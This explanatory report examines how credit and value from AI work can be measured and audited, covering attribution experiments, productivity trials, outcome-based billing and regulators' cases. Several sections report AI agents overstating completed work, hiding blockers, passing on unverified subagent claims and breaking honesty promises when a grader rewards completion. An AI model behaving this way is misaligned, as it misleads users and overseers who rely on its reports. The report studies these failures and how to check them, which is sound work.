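But the agents also made less use of the scale, choosing the exact midpoint in 74% of rounds and never claiming all the responsibility. An agent that answers "half" every time has no self-serving gap, but its answers contain no information about who contributed what. Most of the bias among people came from the more cautious partner, who took 47% of the credit and only 30% of the blame, while among the agents it came mostly from the bolder partner, who took 66% of the credit and 57% of the blame.

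All 800 agents were copies of one older model, Llama-3.3-70B, with prompts that gave them different attitudes to risk, and they played only with each other. So the experiment can't show how a current model would divide credit with a person. It also covers only how credit was shared, because the game fixed the value of each harvest.

### What changed the answer

To divide credit accurately, an AI would have to identify which parts of its answer came from someone else. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Did the Model Use That?* with 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. With each question, the user suggested an answer but said they weren't sure. The model answered, then had to end with a line naming any information it had relied on, or "none".

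The researchers then removed the suggestion and asked the same question four more times. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four attempts without the suggestion. They counted it as not influential if the model gave that answer at least three times without the suggestion, or hadn't given it originally. They left out the cases in between. This is a small counterfactual test, like removing one contributor to see how the result changes.

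Each model's score was its balanced accuracy, the average of how often the model named an influential suggestion and how often it left out one that had made no difference. A model that always writes "none" scores 0.50, because it gets 0% on the first and 100% on the second. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66.

| Model | Named the suggestion when it was influential | Named it when it was not | Balanced accuracy |
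|--|--|--|--|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |

Nine of the eleven resembled the first three rows. When a user's suggestion influenced their answer, they said so in at most 31% of cases. In the rest, they in effect presented the user's answer as their own. GPT-5 mini also underclaimed, often crediting the user for answers it would have given anyway.

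These mistakes can affect the value of an AI's work, though the experiment did not measure value. Suppose an analyst tells an AI that a market probably grew by 8% and asks for an estimate. If the AI returns 8% only because the analyst mentioned it, the firm has paid for an estimate that adds no evidence, but if the AI would have said 8% anyway, its agreement supports the analyst's figure. The analyst can't tell which happened without an accurate account of what the AI relied on. This may be uncommon, since the frontier models adopted a wrong suggestion on at most 6% of the trivia questions and 12% of the questions about misconceptions.

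Zhou and colleagues also found that training helps. They took a model's own answers, changed only the last line to match the result of the removal test, and trained the model on the corrected answers. Four small open models scored between 0.49 and 0.80 on a test of 105 trivia questions before this training, and between 0.85 and 0.90 after it. The 1,708 questions allow a fairer comparison with the frontier models, and three of the trained models scored about 0.80 on them.

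The effect of training depends heavily on which part of the model's output is trained. When the researchers instead taught a model to acknowledge influence in its reasoning, it did so with a balanced accuracy of 0.74 in its reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in its final answer. The kinds of information in the training data also matter. A model trained only on users' suggestions got worse at reporting its reliance on tool output, falling from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on four kinds of information raised that score to 0.84 and also helped with some kinds that were not in the training data, though it hardly helped with notes from the system's operator.

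The removal test is easy here because each of these questions has one short answer. It is harder with a market report, which contains hundreds of choices, because removing one remark from the analyst could change many of them slightly.

### Why agents overstate their work

Most developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. A grader, often another program, scores the agent's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader can't distinguish finished work from a convincing report of finished work, it will reward both.

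In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly such training ties a model's behaviour to what it expects the grader to reward. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The documents for the other copy swapped these two preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor.

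| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards completion | Broke it if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|--|--|--|--|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference is more informative than the individual rates, because the documents contained so much about honesty that they seem to have made the models more honest overall. The difference grew nearly fivefold over the run, which is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it expects the grader to reward. However, the experiment did not use the version of o3 that OpenAI released, and it did not measure false reports about finished work.

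The link to those reports is plausible but unproven. Smyth and colleagues did not test it, though they note that OpenAI blamed o3's false claims about its actions on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. The company responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were still misleading. Perhaps models learn to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that they skipped part of a possible one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the problem persists in a newer model. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he describes GPT-6.2 Astra, from impression rather than measurement, as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will value.

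Smyth and colleagues offer another explanation that doesn't require a faulty grader. If the training tasks were easy enough that agents always did the work they reported, training never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. Agents would claim work they hadn't done only later, on long and tedious jobs where doing the work takes much more effort than claiming it. The remedy for a faulty grader is access to the record of what the agent did, while the remedy for easy tasks is training on tasks long enough that an agent might stop early.

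An agent might also lose track of what it has done. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so many agents replace earlier material with summaries during long sessions. A summary might read "reviewed the billing folder" and omit that the agent skipped six files. This probably isn't the main cause in OverclaimBench, where even the largest collection filled only 76% of the smallest context window among the commercial models. It could matter more in jobs that last for days, which the benchmark doesn't cover.

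Subagents add a similar gap, because the main agent may know their work only from their reports. In a system card passage quoted by Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". If one subagent skips files and reports that it is finished, the main agent can pass on a false claim without having skipped anything itself. That fits the results for Claude Fable 5, whose incomplete reviews were misleading 65% of the time when it worked alone and every time when it had to use subagents. But only 22 of the reviews with subagents were incomplete, and the researchers did not trace the false claims to the subagents' reports.

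Instructions can reduce some omissions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". Instructions that the company added to Codex substantially reduce these omissions, which suggests that the models often have the relevant information and leave it out.

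Asking an agent in general terms to be candid may not be enough. The prompts in OverclaimBench asked agents to explain how they had scoped their reviews, yet most of the incomplete reviews were still misleading. Asking agents to list every file they did not open might work better, and the researchers could test this by adding one sentence to their prompts.

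## The case for independent checking

A list of unopened files would make an agent's report easier to check, but the agent would still be the one writing the list. Workers who estimate their own savings and vendors who publish usage figures are in the same position, since they supply both the claim and the evidence for it. The argument for having somebody else check has four premises:

- A value claim rests on a counterfactual that the claimant did not observe.
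- Claimants' errors tend to favour them.
- Nobody can find the error just by reading the claim.
- Someone with separate evidence and no stake would find errors often enough to justify the cost.

The premise about the counterfactual is true almost by definition, except when the claimant ran a randomised trial and so observed how similar work went without AI, at least on average. The premise doesn't cover the simpler claims that the AI did the work or that the work succeeded, because those concern actual events that left records.

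People's errors tend to favour their own claims, but a stake in the answer isn't the only cause of error. Agents that skipped files usually didn't admit it, and teams in the handgrip test claimed more than 100% of their squeezes. But METR's developers had no obvious reason to exaggerate when they said in 2025 that AI had sped them up. The economists who forecast the result had even less reason, and they were further from the truth. Only the measured times revealed the developers' error, and replacing their estimates with those of disinterested experts would have made it larger.

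Reading a claim more closely seldom shows whether it is true. A false report of a full review looks like a true one, and careful and careless users can leave identical transcripts. Some claims contradict themselves, as when finance chiefs gave answers that implied two different gains from AI, but a contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong.

The least certain premise is that a check pays for itself, because that depends on the firm. Suppose a firm spends $200,000 a year on AI licences and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that keeping the tool would lose it $100,000 a year. A perfect check is worth up to 0.2 × $100,000 = $20,000 in the first year. For a firm a tenth of the size, it is worth up to $2,000, which would hardly pay for a trial. If the firm would keep the tool whatever the result, the check is worth nothing to it, though it might still be valuable to investors who rely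 on the firm's figures.

Checks have found errors in prominent claims. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) recounts the case of A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory whose developers reported in 2023 that it had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets. Critics disputed what the products were and whether they were new. A manual reanalysis in a later correction confirmed 36 of the 40 syntheses still in the analysis and left four inconclusive. The correction also explained that the compounds were new to the prediction platform but not necessarily to science, a much weaker claim than the original report had suggested.

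### Stake, evidence and method

A checker can be independent of the claimant in stake, evidence or method. A checker with no stake gains nothing from either answer. The economists in METR's trial had no stake, but they also had no measurements. Independent evidence is records that the claimant did not produce or select, and an independent method is one that would not repeat the claimant's mistakes.

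| Checker | Stake | Evidence | Method |
|--|--|--|--|
| Second copy of the same model | No bonus at risk, but the same training | Separate only if it inspects the work itself | The same |
| Different model | Similar, perhaps with a rival developer | Separate only if it inspects the work itself | Partly separate |
| Manager | Often chose the tool | Sees results and clients' reactions | Usually compares this year with last |
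| Outside auditor | No stake in the tool, but depends on a fee | Often what the client hands over | Free to choose |

Even a second copy removes some bias, since models grade a patch more accurately in a new conversation than in the one where they wrote it. A different model adds less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer, share a base architecture or are individually accurate. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts a number on the problem for a panel of nine LLM judges. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the panel is worth about

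k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, that is 2.18. By the same formula, adding any number of similar judges could never raise the figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, or 51 cases, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that LLMs also share errors with a different kind of automated judge, and that paying for a vendor's higher tier doesn't cure this.

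Giving a checker better evidence probably matters more than using a different model. A copy of the same model that can query the database is a better check on a refund than a rival's model that can only read the message announcing it. A firm should also test whether an AI checker adds anything. Zheng and colleagues suggest comparing systems with and without an AI critic, using the same model and a similar total computing budget, because the extra computing might otherwise explain the improvement.

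People with a stake in a claim can make it easier to trust by giving up control of some of the evidence. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that four employees of the design-software company Figma ran of its AI tool, Figma Make, which turns written prompts into designs. An outside firm recruited the 100 participants and supervised the sessions, and the tool was assigned at random. But Figma chose the tasks, trained the supervisors, built the timer and analysed the results. The trial is much better evidence than a customer survey by Figma would be, though someone else should repeat it with other tasks.

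### Objections

Some people understate what AI did, so a checker who expects exaggeration may correct in the wrong direction. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) suggests a motive. In its experiment, people paid to destroy the earnings of others who had used a language model, and destroyed more when the use was heavier. A worker whose colleagues feel this way has good reason to say that the AI only fixed the formatting. This is a stronger objection to rules of thumb, such as halving every claimed saving, than to checking, since a trial can reveal a gain larger or smaller than the worker reported.

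Outsiders also know less about the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a business-software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The company supplied data but took no part in the analysis. The researchers found that the additional pull requests were larger than before and leaned towards new features and bug fixes, but they acknowledge that none of their checks measured what the added code accomplished. The company's engineers could judge that better, but they have no such advantage in judging how the work would have gone without AI. It therefore makes sense for insiders to define good work and list the tasks in advance, and for outsiders to randomly choose which tasks involve AI and then measure the results.

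Checkers also have biases and clients. Zheng and colleagues warn that developers' expectations can influence which metrics and successful cases they report, and a researcher known for exposing hype has expectations too. An auditor may want to be hired again. No arrangement removes these pressures, but checkers can't quietly change the metric if they publish their plan beforehand, and publishing the data lets people with other biases try their own analysis.

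The hardest objection to answer is that checking isn't worth the effort, because sometimes that is true. Zheng and colleagues accept that elaborate review may not suit low-risk tasks with easily verified results. A firm that tries to check everything may also end up checking badly. At the software company, the number of pull requests roughly tripled from early 2025, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review filled much of the gap. Carefully inspecting a small random sample would have given the company a better estimate of quality than quickly approving most of the work, though it would not have caught every mistake.

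### What fifty inspections can settle

Suppose an agent reports 1,000 tasks complete. Somebody picks 50 of them at random, inspects the results and finds that 15 are not complete. The other 35 make up 70% of the sample, so about 70% of the 1,000 were probably complete. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/50) ≈ 0.13

where p is the share of the sample that was complete and n is the number inspected. The true number is therefore likely to be between 570 and 830, and the agent's count is far too high either way.

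If each inspection takes 20 minutes, checking the 50 sampled tasks takes about 17 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 1,000. A firm with 10,000 tasks could inspect the same number and get about the same margin of error, because the margin depends almost entirely on sample size. Halving it would take four times as many inspections. Small samples can easily miss rare failures. Even if all 50 tasks had been complete, as many as 6% of the total could still have been incomplete. Someone other than the agent must choose the sample after the agent has reported, and the inspector must examine the actual results instead of the agent's messages.

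The sample doesn't show how much difference the AI made. Suppose exactly 700 tasks were complete. If the staff would have completed 600 in the same time without AI, the AI added 100. If they would have completed none, it added 700, and if they would have completed 800, the firm lost 100 by using it. The sample would look the same in each case. Inspecting all 1,000 tasks would remove the margin of error but wouldn't show which case was true.

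A firm can estimate roughly how much of the reported work is complete from two days of inspection, but to learn what AI added, it needs to see some tasks done without AI. Suppose it randomly assigns tasks to be done with or without AI, and staff would complete 70% with AI and 60% without. The firm would need about 350 tasks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### METR's second experiment

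METR (2026) repeated its trial with newer tools and found that people are increasingly reluctant to work without AI. The experiment began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers, 143 software projects and more than 800 tasks. As before, developers submitted their own tasks for random assignment.

| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|--|--|--|
| 10 from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
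| 47 new participants | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals include zero, so these results alone don't establish that AI saved any time. METR thinks it probably did, and that the true saving was larger than these estimates, because much of the work where AI helps most never entered the experiment. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Some were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

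An experiment can understate the time AI saves if developers choose which tasks to submit. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, and all the tasks take equally long without AI. The true saving is 25%. If the developer holds back half of the tasks that AI speeds up from the experiment, it will show a saving of about 17%. If the developer holds back all of them, it will show none. Random assignment can't correct this, because it happens only after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit.

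METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made more people unwilling to work without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble recording their time, since they often worked on something else while they waited. Some also said the quality of their finished work depended on whether they could use AI.

In this experiment, the independent measure probably understated the gain and may have been less accurate than some of the developers' own estimates. Nobody can tell, because METR considers those estimates unreliable too. A figure is not necessarily accurate just because its source has nothing to sell. However, METR did describe its own data as "an unreliable signal", which a vendor with an 18% saving to advertise would have had little incentive to do.

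METR also released the data, which the blogger TFD (2026) used in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* to estimate an overall speed-up of 6%. The speed-up was 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour and 5% for the rest, which fits METR's explanation. TFD then roughly adjusted for the missing work and arrived at 20%. TFD deliberately made this estimate high by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing, whereas METR thinks the problem affected a minority of each. TFD also chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced larger differences. But anyone with the data can change these choices and see how the results differ, which is some protection against a biased checker.

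### Other ways to run a trial

METR's alternatives include randomising by developer instead of by task, and giving everyone fixed tasks. Other researchers have studied staggered introductions of AI or taken it away temporarily.

| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
|--|--|--|
| Randomising people | The effect of access on a whole job, including changes in the mix of tasks | Needs many people, and volunteers may refuse to go without AI |
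| Fixed tasks | The effect on identical work | The tasks may not resemble the job |
| Staggered introduction | The effect on real output over months | Keen users tend to start first, and non-users run out |
| Temporary withdrawal | What current users lose without AI | Losing AI differs from never having had it |

Randomising people removes the temptation to hold back particular tasks, but output varies more between people than between one person's tasks. If the standard deviation of output across developers is half the average, detecting a 20% gain takes about 100 developers in each group. A large employer can run a trial of that size without asking for volunteers. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment that Alibaba ran in early 2024 with 5,940 customer-service workers, about half of whom got an assistant that suggested diagnoses and solutions. Access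 to the assistant cut the time needed to identify a customer's problem by 7.9% and the length of chats by 1.1%, and slightly raised customers' ratings. Workers used its suggestions in about a fifth of chats, and the estimated effects of using them were roughly four times as large as the effects of having access.

In a randomised experiment, an AI assistant sped up diagnosis, but customers came back with the same problem within three days just as often as before. Among the fifth of workers with the best previous ratings, the assistant lowered ratings and increased repeat contacts. A vendor could quote the faster diagnosis and a sceptic could quote the unchanged repeat contacts, both from the same sound experiment. Even with random assignment, somebody has to decide which outcome matters before the results come in.

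When a trial fixes the tasks, participants can't choose work that suits the AI after learning whether they may use it. In Figma's trial, participants edited a social media design to match a picture. Among those who finished, people using Figma Make took about 20% less time. But the tool also raised product managers' completion rate on the hardest task by 38 percentage points. If it helped weaker participants finish, the comparison of finishing times probably understates the benefit. Counting how many people finish within half an hour would avoid this problem because it includes everyone. The saving may still matter little to an employer, because a product manager without the tool might have handed the job to a designer, and the estimated saving for professional designers was 7.5 minutes in one statistical model and 3 in another.

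When a company introduces AI in stages, people who don't have it yet can serve as the comparison group. At the software company, output per active developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, but He and colleagues put AI's own effect at 1.46 times after removing changes that affected everyone in the same month. A simpler estimate, which treats adoption as a single step, fell from 42% to 22% with the same correction. Two stricter methods compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, and gave about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that the stricter methods mistake some of AI's effect for changes that affected everyone. The data aren't enough to tell whether they are right, because developers chose when to start using AI and only 36 worked without it after the last model release in the study.

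Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, face the same problem with early adopters at Microsoft. They estimate that the tools raised merged pull requests by 24%, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%, compared with a forecast based on engineers who used neither tool. When they set the rollout date three months too early as a test, they found an effect close to zero, as they should. This makes an existing trend a less likely explanation, but early adopters might still have had busier projects in 2026. They also found that Copilot CLI, which Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub makes, was associated with more than twice the gain of Anthropic's Claude Code. The researchers declare their stake as Microsoft employees. But engineers were not randomly assigned to tools, and Microsoft gave only certain divisions and individuals access to Claude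 Code, so a comparison that favors the company's own product needs an outside check.

Researchers can reduce the influence of enthusiasm by finding something else that affects when firms adopt. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) uses the date of each firm's first scheduled contract review with GitHub after the launch of Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant. A review can prompt a firm to adopt Copilot whether or not it was already keen. The method works only if the review affects employment, the outcome the paper studies, through Copilot alone. A firm that draws lots to decide the order of its own rollout doesn't need this assumption.

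Even when nearly everyone uses AI, researchers can study its effects by paying some people to stop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, assigned at random, between May and July 2026. They found no significant difference between the groups in time spent working. They did not measure output, so people may have worked the same hours and achieved less. Only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could take part, which excluded those who value it most, as in METR's experiment. Of those in the two-week group who completed the final survey, 19% had not fully complied.

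Withdrawing AI also changes the baseline. Workers may be out of practice, and their teams may have built routines around AI, so output could fall by more than AI originally added. A short withdrawal can instead understate AI's value, because people can put off the hardest tasks until the tool is back. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of knowledge workers, used a withdrawal of four days, which is short enough for this to happen.

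When a government bans an AI tool, researchers can study the effects of losing it without relying on volunteers. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research that used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in April 2023 to estimate the short-term effects of losing access. According to the review, researchers who study such events often lack detailed data on how workers perform particular tasks. Employers are more likely to have those data and could withdraw AI from randomly chosen teams for a month, but they would risk slower work during that time.

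## Who could audit claims of value, and how

An employer can withdraw AI from some of its own teams, but an investor, a customer or a journal editor has no such control over the work. They depend on what a firm records, what a contract lets them inspect and what the law requires the firm to prove. As of December 2026, no organisation appears to audit how much of a result's value came from AI and how much from people. Several arrangements check parts of that question:

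| Arrangement | Record | Who checks it | Checker's power | Status |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Contribution ledger | Who did what, and when | Anyone with access | None | Prototypes |
| Payment per outcome | Cases the AI closed | The vendor, then the customer | Customer can query the bill or leave | In use |
| US advertising self-regulation | Evidence for a published claim | An industry review body | Recommendations | In use |
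| US consumer and securities law | Public statements and internal records | Regulators and courts | Penalties, bans and, in criminal cases, prison | In use |
| Levels of AI contribution to research | Researchers' account of the AI's role | Journals and conferences | Can refuse a paper | Proposed |
| AI developers' system cards | Company tests and staff surveys | Outside researchers | Criticism | In use |

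### Ledgers of who did what

Many journals ask researchers to use CRediT, a standard list of roles such as writing and data analysis, to say who did what on a paper. *CreditMap*, which Aayam Bansal and Ishaan Gangwani presented at ICML in 2026, adds nine roles for AI and a ledger to record them. Its software intercepts the requests that a researcher's programs send to a language model, so nobody has to reconstruct the AI's part from memory.

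The ledger is tamper-evident. Each entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it, so if someone later edits an old entry, the codes after it no longer match. The codes protect only what is already in the ledger, so they would not reveal that a researcher had pasted in an answer from a chatbot on their phone. Someone who holds the only copy could also hide an edit by recalculating every code after it, unless an outsider had kept some of the original codes.

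Bansal and Gangwani tested how well different records could answer 250 questions about who had contributed what, where they already knew the answers:

| Record | Correct answers |
|--|--|
| Full CreditMap ledger | 94% |
| Roles and timeline | 72% |
| Roles only | 68% |
| Standard CRediT roles | 18% |
| Yes-or-no disclosure of AI use | 0% |

The 0% is unsurprising, because a statement that somebody used AI can't show which step the AI performed. The gap between 72% and 94% is more useful, since it suggests an auditor needs more than a dated list of roles. A third study found that the ledger greatly improved reviewers' sense that credit was fair, but all the reviewers were simulated by language models, so the study provides little evidence about whether people would trust the ledger.

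Other prototypes differ on what to do with the record. *OmniScientist* (2025) proposes that all work on a project, by people and AI, should pass through one central hub, which attaches a permanent history to every document and result. *Clarus* (2026), a system for coordinating AI research agents, calculates each participant's final share of credit from the records of who produced and handed over what. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) includes a short report on a finished collaboration that lists the person's and the AI's contributions side by side. It gives no overall "AI share", on the grounds that a conceptual correction, thousands of lines of code and a researcher's final approval have no common unit.

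That refusal seems right for an audit of value, because a ledger might show that the AI wrote three quarters of the analyst's market report, but it would not show that the analyst, working alone, would have written a report worth 60.

A ledger also can't establish who should answer for the result. *When No One Owns the Judgment* gives the example of a peer reviewer who submits a model's objections to a manuscript but can't defend them. A perfect log would show where the objections came from, but not whether the reviewer understood and agreed with them. The paper proposes checkpoints at which a named person confirms that they understand a judgement, endorse it and will take responsibility for it. People may also disagree with the record itself. In *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a study of image editing with AI, participants did not always divide contributions at the level of detail the editing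 history captured. The paper suggests letting them explain, next to the history, which decisions they consider their own.

### Paying for each resolved case

Some software vendors now charge for results, which gives both vendor and customer a reason to check whether the AI succeeded. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, charges $0.99 each time its AI agent Fin resolves a case. Its billing guide, Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, says an outcome counts when Fin "successfully delivers value".

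A resolution means that the customer either confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more. On the version of Fin that works with other companies' software, a customer counts as having left after 24 hours of silence, according to Fin's pricing page. A customer who gives up in frustration and says nothing therefore counts as a success. Intercom does not charge if Fin detects the frustration and passes the case to a person, or if the customer goes quiet after Fin asks a question instead of giving an answer. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom deducts the charge.

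Suppose a firm gets a bill for 1,000 resolved cases in a month. Of these, 200 reopen. Another 300 would have closed without the AI, because the customers would have found the answer on a help page or the problem would have gone away. The AI was responsible for resolving the other 500.

| Cases | Number |
|--|--|
| Billed as resolved | 1,000 |
| Reopened | −200 |
| Would have closed anyway | −300 |
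| Resolved because of the AI | 500 |

At $0.99 each, the 1,000 billed cases initially cost $990. If all 200 returning customers use the same conversation, the bill falls to $792, or about $1.58 for each of the 500 cases that the AI really resolved. If they phone or start a new conversation instead, the published terms don't provide for a deduction, and the firm pays $1.98 per resolved case. Either price may be a bargain. If a member of staff costs $5 per case, the AI saved $2,500 in staff costs. But a vendor that multiplied all 1,000 billed cases by $5 would advertise a saving of $5,000.

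Intercom's terms give customers a limited right to audit by letting them open every conversation that led to a charge. A firm could read a random sample of 50 and check whether Fin's answers were right. This check would help with the 200 but not with the 300, because a case that would have closed anyway looks just like one that needed the AI.

To find the 300, the firm needs a holdout group, meaning customers it randomly chooses to serve without the AI. Suppose 2,200 customers write in, and the firm sends 200 of them to its old help page and staff queue. The AI bills for 1,000 of the remaining 2,000, and 800 of those cases stay closed, which is 40% of the 2,000. If 30 of the 200 held back (15%) solve their problem before staff reply, the AI's contribution is 25 percentage points, or 500 cases. With so few people held back, the margin of error is about 110 cases either way. The firm also needs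 to contact a sample of silent customers in both groups, because silence could mean they gave up.

Neither of the two public guides to Fin's billing mentions a holdout group, an outside auditor or a dispute procedure, though individual contracts may add them. A dispute procedure would be useful because the rules have gaps. Sher's guide says that firms never pay when a customer explicitly asks for a human agent. But it also says that Intercom will charge if the customer asks for a person, Fin is set to collect some information first, and the customer then stops replying.

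A rival vendor, Zendesk, introduced a stricter test in May 2026. After 72 hours, it uses a language model to check from the conversation whether the AI satisfied the request. Only conversations that pass count against the customer's paid allowance. According to TechRadar's *Zendesk links AI pricing to verified resolution outcomes*, the company calls this independent verification, although the model is its own. The check probably removes some obvious failures, and Zendesk gives up revenue each time a case fails. But the check uses only the text of the conversation, and language models did poorly when Advani tested whether they could detect false success from that kind of evidence. An AWS Marketplace listing for Zendesk's products prices an automated resolution at $1.50 and says that fees are non-refundable except where the law requires it, so a buyer would do well to agree with Zendesk, before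 signing, on how to dispute a resolution.

### Regulators and unsupported claims

Regulators can demand evidence that a customer would not see. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices companies' claims to investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices their claims to customers. Both have acted against false claims about AI, including claims about how much of the work the AI did.

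Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. The SEC found that Presto had claimed its own AI removed the need for human order-takers, even though workers in countries such as the Philippines and India processed the vast majority of orders. The company agreed to stop such violations but, as The D&O Diary notes, paid no civil penalty.

A more serious case concerns Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate. According to *The First Real Test*, a review of SEC cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, he is accused of raising more than $40 million by saying that Nate's AI completed purchases without human help, with a success rate of 93% to 97%. Prosecutors say the real automation rate was "effectively zero" and that contractors in a call centre placed the orders. Saniger has pleaded not guilty, and the court scheduled a status conference for November 5,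 2026. Earlier SEC cases against companies for overstating their AI ended in settlements, so this could be the first to test the charge at trial.

The FTC's cases come closer to claims about money. In August 2025 the FTC accused Air AI of telling small businesses that its conversational AI could replace human customer-service staff and, along with its other services, earn them large sums. The settlement, reached in March 2026, bans Air AI from selling business opportunities and from making earnings claims without adequate evidence. The judgment was for $18 million, but the operators will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford more. In August 2026 the FTC finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over false claims about "Active Listening", an AI-powered marketing service.

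Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen FTC cases of this kind in 2025 and notes that many involved claims made to other businesses. Most claims about AI's value at work are aimed at firms, and the FTC requires the same standard of evidence for them as for claims made to consumers. However, Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service. That case was about a tool that could write fake customer reviews, so dropping it doesn't show that the agency has become more tolerant of exaggerated performance claims.

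The clearest ruling on productivity comes from the National Advertising Division, a body with no legal power that the American advertising industry set up in 1971 to review advertisements. *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (National Advertising Division, 2025) examined Microsoft's statement that 67%, 70% and 75% of users "say they are more productive" after successively longer periods with its AI assistant. The figures came from a survey in which 885 users rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale.

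The reviewers found that the survey measured perceived productivity and so could not support what they read as an objective claim. They read it that way despite the word "say" because the exact percentages and periods made it sound like a measurement. This is a strict reading of a sentence that was literally true, but METR's trial gives good reason for it, since developers there would also have said that they were more productive. Microsoft disagreed with the reasoning but promised to follow the recommendation to drop the claim or explain its basis.

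During the inquiry, Microsoft withdrew its bolder claims, including that first drafts were written 43% faster, that 420 hours were saved daily, and that the projected return over three years was 112% to 457%. The reviewers never ruled on these claims as a result, so nobody outside the inquiry learned how good the evidence was.

The division also takes few cases. *NAD Continues To Scrutinize AI Claims* (Mon, 2026) counts four AI inquiries in the 12 months to June. Kilpatrick's *AI Claims Under the Microscope* describes another, which closed in August, into a fall-detection system whose maker called it "proven to reduce falls, risk, and costs".

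These cases only required showing that people were taking the orders or that the evidence didn't fit the claim. Nobody had to estimate what would have happened without the AI. A claim of a 40% gain based on a poor before-and-after comparison would be harder to challenge, because a regulator would have to argue about the counterfactual.

Disclosure to investors may become more detailed. In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies report separately, where material, on how AI affects their internal operations and their dealings with consumers. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) notes that the recommendation is not a rule. It also reports that David Woodcock, the SEC's head of enforcement, told Reuters in October that the agency was reviewing what AI companies tell investors.

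### Credit in research

Journals and conferences have a different kind of power because they can refuse to publish. *When No One Owns the Judgment* recounts how, in 2026, ICML barred some of its reviewers from using language models and hid prompts in papers to catch those who did. The conference then rejected hundreds of submissions connected with reviews that seemed to break the rule. This audit carried penalties, but it tested only whether reviewers had used AI, not what the AI had contributed.

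Caparelli Piochi, in *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a position paper presented at the same conference, proposes replacing such yes-or-no rules with four levels:

| Level | What the AI does | How the paper credits it |
|--|--|--|
| Tool | Carries out specified calculations | Citation or mention in the methods |
| Assistant | Suggests options, and a person decides | Acknowledgement with details of the model |
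| Collaborator | Proposes hypotheses and designs experiments, and a person validates them | Structured statement of its contribution |
| Autonomous discoverer | Does the research from start to finish | Mandatory AI contributor section |

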